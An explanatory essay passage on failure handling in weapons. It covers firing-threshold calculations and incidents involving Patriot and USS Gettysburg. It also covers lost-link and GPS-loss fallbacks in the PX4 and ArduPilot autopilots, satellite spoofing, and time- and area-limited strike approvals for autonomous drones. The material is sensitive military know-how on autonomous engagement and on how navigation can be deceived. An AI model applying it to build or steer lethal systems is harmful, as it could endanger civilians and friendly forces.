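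Two of the 2021 guide's design rules, which it calls precepts, now suggest treating the system and its weapon differently after a failure. Precept DSP-11 calls for a preset safe state after a safety-significant failure, with an explanation that requires "safe and graceful degradation" of the system. Under precept DSP-14, the weapon should respond to a critical fault in a fail-safe way and should not select and engage targets by itself. A critical fault is an identified fault that could affect the safety of an engagement, which would probably include a broken camera but not a broken cabin heater. The advice does not rule out an operator continuing to fire manually.

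Both precepts used "shall" in the draft presented at a robotics conference in *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Alex and Demmick, 2018). The published guide uses the weaker "should", and programmes may depart from a precept if they document their reasons and the right authority accepts the risk.

To build the split, designers have to keep a fault in one half from reaching the other. The guide suggests several measures:

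- Run safety checks on a separate processor. Its example is a ground vehicle whose stability checks don't share a processor with its navigation software.
- Disconnect the firing circuit from the vehicle's power until someone intends to fire, so that a short circuit can't set off the weapon.
- Install at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent firing without the other.
- Keep AI from controlling or bypassing the arming mechanism.

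The two halves can also apply different voting rules to the same three computers. If movement needs two to agree and firing needs all three, the machine from the earlier example keeps moving in 97.2 per cent of missions, but its weapon keeps working in only 72.9 per cent (*r*³). The chance that faulty computers agree on a wrong order to fire also falls, from at most 2.8 per cent to at most 0.1 per cent.

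### A patrol drone, a cheap munition and a gun

Shutting down the weapons but continuing to fly works best on a large patrol drone that carries missiles. If its targeting camera fails, the drone can disconnect the missiles, leaving them on their racks, then report the fault and fly home on its three flight computers.

The two halves still share some parts, however. If the satellite receiver gives a false position, locking the missiles prevents a strike in the wrong place, but the drone may be unable to navigate home. When it does land, it still has live missiles on board. The guide describes a drone whose weapon failed to release, and recommends that designers give the ground crew a way to make the rack and the weapon safe.

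A fault that affects a whole fleet may send all the drones home at once, and a fallback that is sensible for one drone alone may then put it in another's path. Demmick cites the mid-air collision over Überlingen, in Germany, where two aircraft collided because both descended to avoid each other.

A cheap attack drone that flies into its target can't easily disable its weapon and keep moving, because its body is the weapon and it may have only one processor, one camera and one battery. If it did keep flying with the weapon disabled, it would carry an unexploded warhead until the battery ran out.

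Designers can still make its fuze fail-silent at little cost. A watchdog timer could leave the warhead unarmed if the program crashes. For the steering, they might accept what *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) calls fail-degradation, meaning reduced but still safe function. The paper recommends this where full redundancy would cost too much. For example, a separate small chip might hold the wings level so that the weapon glides straight ahead, though that is safe only if the ground ahead is empty.

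A commander may see little reason to pay for more than one computer in each munition, since buying extra munitions also provides redundancy. Suppose ten simple munitions cost as much as seven with three computers each. If *r* is 0.9 as before, about nine of the ten will work, compared with 6.8 of the seven, so the simple version is better value for the attack. But it also produces an average of one failed munition per batch, compared with 0.2 for the other version, which puts the people underneath at greater risk.

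Treating movement and firing separately offers almost no benefit for a defensive gun, because the gun doesn't move. Firing is the function that most needs to keep working after a failure, which requires spare trackers, different kinds of radar, and ideally a second gun covering the same piece of sky.

Some of the guide's advice is also riskier to follow when a missile is seconds away. The guide warns that a defensive weapon could fire at a false radar image if its power source is still connected, which is a reason to connect the power as late as possible. But any delay in connecting it uses up time the gun needs. Handing the gun to an operator, as DSP-14 allows, may not leave enough time for a shot either.

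One reasonable compromise is to restrict the gun in steps as its trackers fail. With three trackers, the two healthy ones can outvote a faulty one, and the gun keeps firing. A designer could argue that losing one tracker isn't yet a critical fault, because the system still works. The remaining two then work as a fail-silent pair, and the gun holds fire if they disagree. When only one tracker is left, the gun stops choosing targets and fires only on an operator's order. If all three channels run the same classifier, a detected fault in it should take the gun straight to that last step, however many trackers are healthy.

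## When does holding fire cost lives?

Every step in that sequence makes the gun less ready to fire, which protects friendly aircraft but exposes the people behind the gun. The American Patriot system has failed both friendly aircraft and the people it defends. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army's research laboratory who worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

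### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery guarding the air base there did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

After the radar detects a possible Scud, the software uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where the object will appear next. It then processes only the echoes from a limited area around that point, called the range gate. An object inside the gate counts as a confirmed Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the software filters out the real missile.

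The clock counted tenths of a second, and the software converted the count into seconds using 24 binary digits. A tenth can't be written exactly in binary, just as a third can't be written exactly in decimals, so the conversion lost about a ten-millionth of a second per count. The error grew for as long as the battery stayed on.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
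|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot loses a Scud when the gate has shifted by half its size, which happens after about 20 hours of running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. Patriot's designers had expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours and to face aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. The shift grows with the target's speed, and Scuds flew at about five times the speed of sound.

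The system at Dhahran couldn't track the Scud, so nobody there decided to hold fire. No part had broken, so the system detected no fault that would have triggered a fallback.

Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. A 90-second restart every four hours would have put the battery out of action for about 0.6 per cent of the time. Six batteries protected the airfields and ports around Dhahran, so their crews could perhaps have staggered the restarts. In this case a short planned stop was safer, because running without a break made the battery useless.

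The Army had two weeks' warning of the problem. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, and on 11 February their data showed that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. American commanders had decided against using the recorders because they feared the devices could cause an unexpected shutdown. Army officials assumed that other users didn't run their Patriots for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February and warned users on 21 February about "very long run times", without saying how long that was. The software reached Dhahran the day after the Scud hit.

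Firing might not have saved the soldiers. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public dispute over how well Patriot worked.

In 1987, missiles from an Iraqi aircraft hit the US Navy frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. The ship carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can shoot down missiles at close range without an order, but the gun never fired.

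### The Tornado that did not answer

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counts eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. But Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

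The first was a British Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. A Patriot crew mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and fired in self-defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

Patriot's software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to IFF ("identification friend or foe"). With IFF, a ground station or ship sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft automatically sends a coded reply. The missile criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A jet descending towards its base met these criteria. The investigators thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the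 known threat from Iraq.

The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They also knew little about the surrounding airspace, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The battery could check encrypted IFF, but nobody had loaded the codes for an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft were using.

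The Tornado's encrypted IFF had passed a check before engine start, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any signals during the mission. The most likely reason was a power supply failure, and some power failures did not show up in the cockpit. In a press report archived by the AI Incident Database, a defence official says there should have been a warning light, but a power failure had disabled it. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also blamed the IFF equipment and found no negligence by the Patriot crew.

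The Tornado's IFF equipment had failed silent, which is often what designers want. The silence was dangerous here because Patriot's software treated it as a sign of a missile. Designers who make a part fail-silent therefore need to find out what every other system does when that part stops sending signals.

Procedures existed for aircraft with broken IFF, but the Tornado's crew could follow them only if they knew about the fault. The officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended a warning that works in every failure mode and a test of each aircraft's IFF after take-off.

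### How the precaution led to the next shot

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby while the control computers stayed in automatic mode. The computers could still pick out targets, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

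This is Hawley's account, not the official inquiry's. According to US Central Command's summary, reported in another article in the AI Incident Database, a Patriot battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile.

If Hawley is right, the precaution meant that ordering the launchers to "ready", previously their normal condition, removed the last barrier to a shot. The crews had changed the launchers' state but not the system's mode. Switching to semi-automatic mode, or requiring a separate order to fire, would have given the commanders their second look.

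The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get authorisation, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. In less than two weeks, the response to unintended engagements had created a serious risk that Patriot would fail to stop an incoming missile, though Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles.

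### Deriving a firing threshold

Commanders can calculate how the two risks compare. Let *p* be the probability that a radar track is hostile, *W* the number of lives lost from a wrong shot, and *M* the number lost from a missed threat.

If the crew fire, the expected loss is the chance that the track is friendly multiplied by the loss from shooting it down, or (1 − *p*)*W*. If they hold fire, the expected loss is *pM*. Firing does less expected harm when (1 − *p*)*W* is smaller than *pM*, which rearranges to:

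*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

Suppose a track is either a friendly jet with two people on board or a missile heading for a building with 30 people inside. The threshold for firing is a 2/32 chance, or about 0.06, that the track is a missile. Out of 16 tracks at that threshold, 15 would be jets and one would be a missile. Shooting at all of them would kill 30 aircrew, and ignoring all of them would kill the 30 people in the building. By this reckoning, a crew should sometimes fire at a track that is very probably friendly.

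If the friendly aircraft would be an airliner with 290 people on board, the threshold rises to 290/320, or about 0.91. An analyst interviewed by the American Homefront Project (2025), a public-radio reporting project, describes a warship crew that faced this problem and mistook an Airbus airliner for an F-14 fighter descending to attack their ship.

The simple formula assumes that every shot hits. If a shot would stop a real missile only half the time, firing saves half as many people, so *M* should be halved. If the crew are unsure what kind of friendly aircraft it might be, *W* is an average. The table shows how much these changes matter.

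| If the track is friendly, it is | *W* | Lives a shot would save, on average | Fire if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A two-seat jet | 2 | 30 | 0.06 |
| A two-seat jet, and shots stop half of all missiles | 2 | 15 | 0.12 |
| Probably a jet, with a 1 in 20 chance of an airliner | 16.4 | 30 | 0.35 |
| An airliner with 290 people | 290 | 30 | 0.91 |

A crew can also wait. Suppose *p* is 0.1, and a shot now would stop a real missile nine times in ten, while a shot in 20 seconds would stop it eight times in ten. With the two-seat jet and the 30 people, the expected loss is 2.1 lives from firing now and 3 from never firing. Waiting reduces it to 0.6 if 20 seconds is long enough to learn what the track is. The crew who shot down the Tornado might have been in this position, since they had about a minute and the software would probably have corrected itself.

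### When the fault is in *p*

The threshold helps only if *p* is roughly right, and *p* depends on how common hostile tracks are. The Defense Science Board compares the nine missile engagements of 2003 with about 41,000 coalition flights, or one missile for roughly every 4,600 flights. Starting from those odds, a crew would need evidence about 300 times more likely to come from a missile than from a friendly jet before *p* reached 0.06. The board also notes that 60 Patriot units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very rare mistake could lead to a death.

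A faulty sensor can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a ship sees 100,000 tracks, of which 100 are missiles and 99,900 are friendly aircraft. Missiles never answer an IFF signal, and friendly aircraft fail to answer 1 per cent of the time. The silent tracks will then be 100 missiles and 999 aircraft, so the probability *p* that a silent track is a missile is 100/1,099, or about 0.09. The ship fires because that is above the threshold for a two-seat jet.

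Suppose the ship's own IFF equipment has broken and receives no replies. Every track now appears silent, so silence is no evidence that a track is hostile, and the true *p* is 0.001. But the software still calculates 0.09, about 90 times too high, and recommends firing at tracks that are 99.9 per cent likely to be friendly. No choice of *W* and *M* corrects this, because the software gets *p* wrong before it compares it with the threshold.

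Designers can allow for faulty equipment when they calculate *p*. If they assume a 1 per cent chance that the ship's equipment is broken, *p* for a silent track falls to about 0.05, just under the threshold. But the ship would then always need evidence beyond silence before firing at a real missile. A better approach is to test the equipment on aircraft that the crew already know are friendly. If a whole group of them stops answering at once, the ship's receiver is more likely to have failed than all their transponders. The software should then stop counting silence as evidence and alert the crew.

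At Dhahran, the fault pushed the estimate in the opposite direction. The software discarded the Scud's radar echoes, so there was no confirmed track to apply even the lowest threshold to.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in much the same position as the imaginary ship on the night of 21–22 December 2024. It was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from missiles and drones launched by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The cruiser's crew mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier for anti-ship missiles and fired at both. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit, the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target, and everyone survived. The ship's captain decided to fire, but an automatic system using the same information could easily have made the same mistake.

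TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation on the state of the equipment:

- The ship's IFF had failed intermittently in several ways, including showing out-of-date information.
- Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had dropped out repeatedly.
- The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
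- A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

The people on watch didn't know the IFF wasn't working. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were both working, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The ship's systems listed the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". After someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", the officer on watch for the carrier group gave no cease-fire order for almost five minutes.

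Faulty equipment was only part of the cause. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the finding that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". Investigators concluded that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shot. The Washington Times (2025) mentions "multiple data points" that should have identified the aircraft as friendly. The cruiser had also operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

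In its short summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames training, teamwork and a failure to challenge the decision, but leaves out the equipment. That omission is hard to justify. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board", and the Navy has spent more than $55 million fixing faults in the combat system since the incident. A well-trained crew might still have overcome the bad data. If the watch had known about the IFF problem, they would have had good reason to ignore a missing reply.

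### Is it right to count lives like this?

Many people would object that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone. A crew that shoots down an airliner kills the passengers, while a crew that lets a missile through fails to stop someone else from killing. The formula can partly account for this objection by giving more weight to deaths from a wrong shot. If each of those deaths counts ten times as much, *W* for the two-seat jet becomes 20, and the threshold rises from 0.06 to 0.4. Commanders could use a similar weighting if they think aircrew accept risks that airline passengers don't.

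Weighting won't satisfy people who think some killings are simply forbidden. Germany's constitutional court took a similar view in 2006, when it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. There, the pilots would know that innocent passengers were on board, but an air defence crew has only a probability, and *p* never quite reaches 1. A ban on any risk of killing innocent people would rule out every shot, even at real missiles, so even a strict opponent of weighing lives has to accept some risk or give up air defence.

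The numbers are also largely guesses, because a crew seldom knows whether a missile will hit a barracks or empty sand. With two people in the friendly jet, the threshold is 0.17 if the missile threatens 10 people but 0.007 if it threatens 300. A commander who programmed 0.06 into a weapon would be claiming far more precision than anyone has. Still, some conclusions hold across the whole range. If the target could be either a missile or an airliner carrying 290 people, the threshold stays at about 0.5 or higher even when the missile threatens 300.

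Designers set a level of risk even if they refuse to put a number on it. Patriot's software used broad criteria to identify missiles, and those criteria set the risk to friendly aircraft, whether or not anyone had calculated it. If the programmers had written down the threshold they were aiming for, air force planners could have challenged it before the war.

It also matters who sets the threshold for firing. The Patriot crew who fired at the Tornado believed they were defending themselves, and people under attack have good reason to prefer a low threshold. The Tornado's crew bore the risk but had no say in it. It is fairer to give the decision to a headquarters responsible for both the batteries and the aircraft, as the Air Force roughly did in April 2003. But a headquarters needs time to answer, and there may not be enough when a ballistic missile is approaching. The headquarters could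 instead agree the criteria before the battery is switched on, including how they should change when the IFF fails.

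## What should a weapon do when it loses its radio link or satellite navigation?

Agreeing the criteria in advance matters most when a machine is out of contact, because headquarters can't approve a shot or call one off. Engineers call the loss of the radio or data connection between a machine and its operator a *lost link*. The machine can't tell from silence alone whether an enemy is jamming the radio, a hill is blocking the signal or the operator has died. Its designers therefore have to decide beforehand whether it should stop or carry on when the link is lost.

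### What silence can mean

Nuclear planners faced the same choice with crewed bombers. From the late 1950s, American bombers launched on an alert would fly to a set point outside the Soviet Union and turn back unless they received a coded order to attack. A bomber whose radio failed would therefore turn back even if the United States had ordered an attack, so a broken radio couldn't start a war.

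The Soviet Union worried that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation, so it built a system called Perimeter, which entered service in the 1980s. By most accounts, leaders had to switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the links to the high command were dead, the authority to launch passed to a few officers in a bunker.

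Each British prime minister writes a letter of last resort by hand to the commander of each missile submarine, who opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The letter may tell the commander not to retaliate, so losing contact with the government does not necessarily lead to an attack.

A weapon designed to stop when it loses its link must receive the order to attack, while one designed to carry on must receive any order to cancel. Suppose a commander sends out 100 drones and later wants to cancel five of the attacks, but 30 per cent of the links fail at the decisive moment.

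- If each drone needs a final go-ahead, about 28 of the 95 wanted attacks don't happen, and no unwanted attack does.
- If each drone carries on unless someone recalls it, all 95 wanted attacks go ahead, but so do one or two of the five that the commander tried to cancel.

On average, that means 28.5 lost attacks if the weapons abort and 1.5 unwanted attacks if they carry on, so carrying on does less harm only if an unwanted attack is less than 19 times as bad as a lost one. A commander might accept that assumption for small drones aimed at tanks on an empty plain, but would hardly accept it for a nuclear bomber.

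Submarines and some drones deliberately stay off the radio to avoid detection. The Department of Defense guide advises that an unmanned system be able to tell a planned loss of communications from an unexpected one. If nobody programs a response, the machine usually keeps doing what it was doing. In one of the guide's examples, an aircraft with no return points in its software keeps flying until it is out of range.

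### How a drone handles a lost link

The two open-source autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot have public manuals that show the options in detail. Each handles a lost link as a *state machine*, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Combining PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* with ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* gives roughly this sequence:

1. **Connected.** The ground station regularly sends a short "heartbeat" message, and each one restarts a timer on the drone.
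2. **Timeout.** If no heartbeat arrives for a set time, 10 seconds by default in ArduPilot's advanced system, the drone treats the link as lost. At 30 metres a second, it has flown another 300 metres by then.
3. **Hold.** The drone hovers or circles for a set delay, which gives the operator a chance to regain control. Users can lengthen the delay for long flights on which the link comes and goes.
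4. **Action.** When the delay ends, the drone carries out the fallback that its owner chose. The owner can also switch the fallback off, and then the drone continues its mission.
5. **Reconnection.** If the link recovers, ArduPilot by default sends the aircraft back to the part of the mission that it was flying when the link failed.

Every fallback has a hazard that is worse, or at least different, when the aircraft carries weapons.

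| Fallback | What the aircraft does | Hazard if it is armed | What an enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hovers or circles | Uses up its battery or fuel and may fall on people below | A slow, predictable target |
| Return | Flies to a preset point | Brings live weapons back to its own crew | The attack stops, and the route may reveal the launch site |
| Land | Comes down where it is | Leaves weapons for whoever reaches it first | A drone to study or reuse |
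| Disarm | Stops its motors at once | Falls with its weapons on board | A wreck, perhaps with a usable warhead |
| Terminate | Crashes on purpose or opens a parachute | May explode where it lands | One drone fewer |
| Continue | Carries on with its mission | Attacks although nobody can call it off | Little, unless false position data divert it |

In PX4, "disarm" means stopping the motors, not making the warhead safe. Anyone who adapts the software for a weapon could easily misread the term.

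ArduPilot's advanced options were first developed to meet the rules of the Outback Challenge, a drone competition, which put the safety of the surrounding airspace ahead of saving the aircraft. To terminate a flight, the software cuts the throttle and moves the control surfaces to their limits, so that the aircraft spins into the ground. It does this only if the user has set one parameter to a particular number. With any other value, the autopilot only reports that the flight should be terminated. This is useful in test flights, but if the crew forgot to change the setting afterwards, the software would not terminate a flight when it needed to.

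PX4 ranks its fallbacks by severity and takes the more severe one if two apply. If losing manual control calls for a return and losing the data link calls for a landing, the drone lands. This makes its behaviour predictable, but the ranking is the same wherever the drone is, and landing in a town may be more dangerous than returning. A weapon's fallback has to depend on where it is, so it would need more than a fixed ranking.

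The heartbeat also tests the link in only one direction. The autopilot can detect whether it is receiving messages from the ground, but not whether the ground is receiving its messages. If only the link from the drone to the ground fails, the operator may see a blank screen and assume that the drone is flying home while it continues its mission. Letting friendly troops enter the area could then put them in danger, because the drone never started its fallback.

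### Losing satellite navigation too

A drone can fly home only if it knows where it is. When PX4 loses its position in autonomous flight, it tries to return, which requires a valid global position and a stored home position. If it has no global position, it tries to land, which requires an estimate of its local movement. Without that, it simply descends. A fixed-wing drone first circles at a constant bank angle for a set time in case the position comes back, and if it doesn't, the drone comes down wherever the wind has carried it.

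PX4 has another safeguard that sends the drone home when its remaining flight time falls to the time it needs to get there. This safeguard never triggers without a valid position, and the operator gets no warning that it has stopped working.

ArduPilot's developers call losing both satellite navigation and the radio link a "dual loss", and users can set the aircraft to terminate its flight immediately when this happens. That makes sense over the Outback, because the aircraft might leave its permitted airspace and nobody could guide it back. In a war, one jammer can block both signals, so this setting would let the enemy bring down every drone within range.

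The alternative is to navigate without satellites. The simplest method, *dead reckoning*, calculates position from speed, heading and time. Suppose a drone is 40 kilometres from home and flies back at 20 metres a second using its airspeed sensor and compass. An unmeasured crosswind of 5 metres a second would put it 10 kilometres off course by the time it should have arrived. Cameras that compare the ground with a stored map can correct much of this error, but they are of little use over open sea, fresh snow or cloud.

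If a fixed-wing drone loses satellite navigation but has a working airspeed sensor, PX4 doesn't treat its position as lost. The owner can set a separate limit on the estimated position error. Without one, the drone may keep flying towards a home position that its software has put in the wrong place.

False satellite data can be more dangerous than none, because the drone still appears to have a valid position and every fallback remains available. If the drone uses that position to return, it ends up in the wrong place, and its geofence, the software boundary it may not cross, shifts by the same error. Comparing satellite data with other sensors catches sudden jumps far better than slow drifts.

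### Fallbacks that an enemy can trigger

An enemy should gain little by forcing the machine into its safe state. Thorough testing doesn't help with this, because a fallback that works reliably is also more useful to an enemy who can trigger it.

The best-known possible case is that of an American RQ-170, a stealthy reconnaissance drone that came down largely intact in Iran, which displayed it in December 2011. Iranian officials said their electronic-warfare unit had brought it down. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that Iran had cut the drone's links and fed it false positions so that it landed where Iran wanted. American officials blamed a malfunction. The drone's military navigation equipment should have been hard to deceive, and in Iran's display banners hid its underside, where landing damage would have shown. No public evidence has settled the matter. Even on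 the American account, the drone's fallback neither brought it home nor destroyed it, and Iran later said it had copied the design.

Engineers at the University of Texas at Austin have shown in public tests that this kind of deception can work against civilian equipment. In 2012 they used false satellite signals to make a small helicopter drone descend. A year later they steered a yacht off course in the Mediterranean while its instruments showed it on track. Civilian receivers can't use the encrypted signals available to the American military, so the tests don't show that Iran did the same.

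Designers can reduce what the enemy gains from jamming without giving up the return-home fallback. Jamming weakens with distance, so a drone could retreat along its own route until the link recovers, then request new orders instead of going all the way home. The crew could choose a return point away from the launch site, so that an enemy who follows the drone doesn't find them. The drone could also erase its sensitive data before it lands. But each measure depends on some function still working. Retreating along the route, for example, requires navigation.

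Switching the fallback off doesn't remove the enemy's influence either. The drone will carry on despite jamming, but the enemy can still block an order to recall it. If the target has moved and a school bus is now parked there, the operator may see the bus through another drone's camera and be unable to call off the attack.

### Carrying on in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine jam radio and satellite signals so heavily that a drone that turned back whenever it lost its link would seldom reach its target. Some drones therefore trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect. Others have software that follows a target after an operator has marked it on the screen, so the drone can finish its approach if the picture cuts out. Long-range drones mostly fly a stored route and may have no link at all.

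The small drones used in Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, were designed to carry on if they lost their signal. Ukraine's security service launched them from lorries deep inside Russia and attacked four airfields. According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’*, some of the drones lost their signal and switched to "a pre-planned route using AI". Their warheads activated automatically after the drones made contact with specific targets.

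That account leaves the role of AI unclear, since an ordinary autopilot can follow a stored route. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) identifies the software as ArduPilot, which let the drones continue when their pilots temporarily lost the signal. It also mentions reports that the planners used old Russian aircraft in museums to train software to hit the planes' weak spots. The defence publisher Janes thinks operators probably took manual control near the targets.

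It is also unclear what set off the warheads. "Making contact" suggests a switch that closes on impact. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Security Service posts video of Operation Spider's Web* (2025), which summarises the same statement, reports that the warheads detonated "upon reaching their targets". That could mean software decided when the drone had arrived. The difference matters because software with a false position might detonate the warhead at a car park, although an impact switch would also go off if the drone hit one.

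The security service was describing its own success, and some of its figures are disputed. It counted 41 aircraft hit, while American officials told Reuters the number was nearer 20. But there is little reason to doubt that drones can follow a route without a link, since publicly available software has let them do so for years.

The operation also suited this approach unusually well because the targets were large aircraft parked on military airfields, Ukrainian planners had chosen them in advance, and few civilians were likely to be nearby. A drone that loses its link while chasing a lorry through a village poses a much greater risk to civilians.

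### Drones that cross the wrong border

Long-range drones have put people at risk in countries outside the war. During 2026, Ukrainian drones bound for targets in north-western Russia repeatedly entered Finland and the Baltic states. Defence Minister Martin Herem counted 39 incursions on 12 days and six drones that fell on Estonian territory (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026). One hit the chimney of a power station. In October another drone crashed in Lithuania and damaged a moving car without hurting the person inside (Daily Baltic, *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania*, 2026).

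Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026) reports that Finland's police and border guard investigated four Ukrainian drones that fell there in the spring of 2026 and concluded that nobody had aimed them at Finland. Strong interference with satellite navigation in the eastern Gulf of Finland and the weather had both affected the drones' course, much as wind would in the dead-reckoning example above. All four drones carried explosives, but only one exploded when it fell, so the others were a hazard to whoever found them.

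The causes elsewhere are less certain. Ukraine said that Russian electronic warfare might have diverted the drone that crashed in Lithuania. Herem listed route-setting mistakes, technical errors, and Russian jamming or gunfire as possible causes in Estonia. He had no confirmed explanation for a drone that flew over Lithuania and Latvia before entering Estonia on 11 November. It isn't publicly clear which fallback, if any, these drones were following when they crossed the border.

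Herem pointed out that Ukraine had used thousands of drones near Estonia in the same period. If "thousands" meant 5,000, fewer than one in a hundred entered Estonian airspace. The true share is probably higher, because Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently. In August someone found the wreckage of a drone near Aakre, and the authorities still don't know when it arrived.

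A drone that hits nobody can still cause disruption. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace one night in November. NATO sent up fighters, and one of the warnings to take shelter covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people. *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026) reports that Latvia launched an interceptor drone at an intruder later that month. The interceptor returned to its launch site, and the military did not identify where the intruder had come from.

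Stray drones also make deliberate incursions harder to recognise. In September 2025 around 20 Russian drones entered Poland. The Polish government called this deliberate, while Belarus said jamming had sent the drones off course. Since jamming does divert drones, a government can blame it for a deliberate incursion, and an accident can look like an attack.

A drone that has lost its position data can't use a geofence to stay within a border, but its software can still enforce a time limit. If the drone should reach its target after three hours, the software could end the flight after three and a half. This limits how far the drone can stray, but it doesn't ensure that the ground below is empty.

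### Permission that expires

A weapon that loses its link can be allowed to continue, but only against targets a human has already chosen, within a fixed area, and until a set time. This is a middle course between stopping at every lost link and carrying on without limits. The limits on targets and time come from precept DSP-14 in the Department of Defense guide, which also shaped the patrol boat's response to a lost link. The guide advises that the time limit should suit the mission but doesn't specify one.

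The expiry time deals with a problem that the Pentagon recognised in an earlier version of the guide, *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007). The 2007 guide warns that, without direct human control, a weapon could strike a target "that is no longer hostile". A human might notice that the situation had changed and hold fire.

Planners can estimate how long an approval should last. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the target is valid when the operator approves it, and let τ be the average time before such a target moves away or stops being valid. If the change is equally likely at any moment, the probability that the target is still valid after time *t* is *p*₀*e*^(−*t*/τ). If the commander requires a probability of at least *p*ₘ, the approval should expire after:

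*T* = τ ln(*p*₀/*p*ₘ)

The table uses 0.95 for *p*₀ and 0.8 for *p*ₘ. The average times are invented for illustration.

| Target | Average time before it changes (τ) | Approval expires after (*T*) |
|---|---|---|
| Parked bomber | 10 hours | 103 minutes |
| Lorry at a roadside stop | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Mobile rocket launcher | 10 minutes | 1.7 minutes |

A single expiry time for every mission would therefore be far too long for some targets or needlessly short for others. The calculation assumes that the drone learns nothing new on the way. If its camera follows the lorry continuously, the lorry can't slip away unnoticed, and the approval could last longer. The camera may still miss a crew trying to surrender, though.

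The area limit prevents a different mistake, attacking the wrong lorry. A lorry driving off at 15 metres a second can be 4.5 kilometres away after five minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 64 square kilometres. A drone allowed to search that whole circle could find several similar lorries and mistake one of them for its target. With strikes limited to within 200 metres of the original spot, the drone will more often find nothing and have to give up.

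Both limits depend on parts that can fail. If the drone loses satellite navigation, it may be unable to confirm that it is inside the area, and the safest rule is then to treat the approval as expired. Many machines also take the time from satellites, so false signals could corrupt the timer as well as the position. A cheap onboard quartz clock typically drifts by no more than a few seconds a day, so it is accurate enough to time a five-minute approval. If the software crashes, it must not restart the countdown from the beginning, because repeated reboots could then extend an old approval indefinitely.

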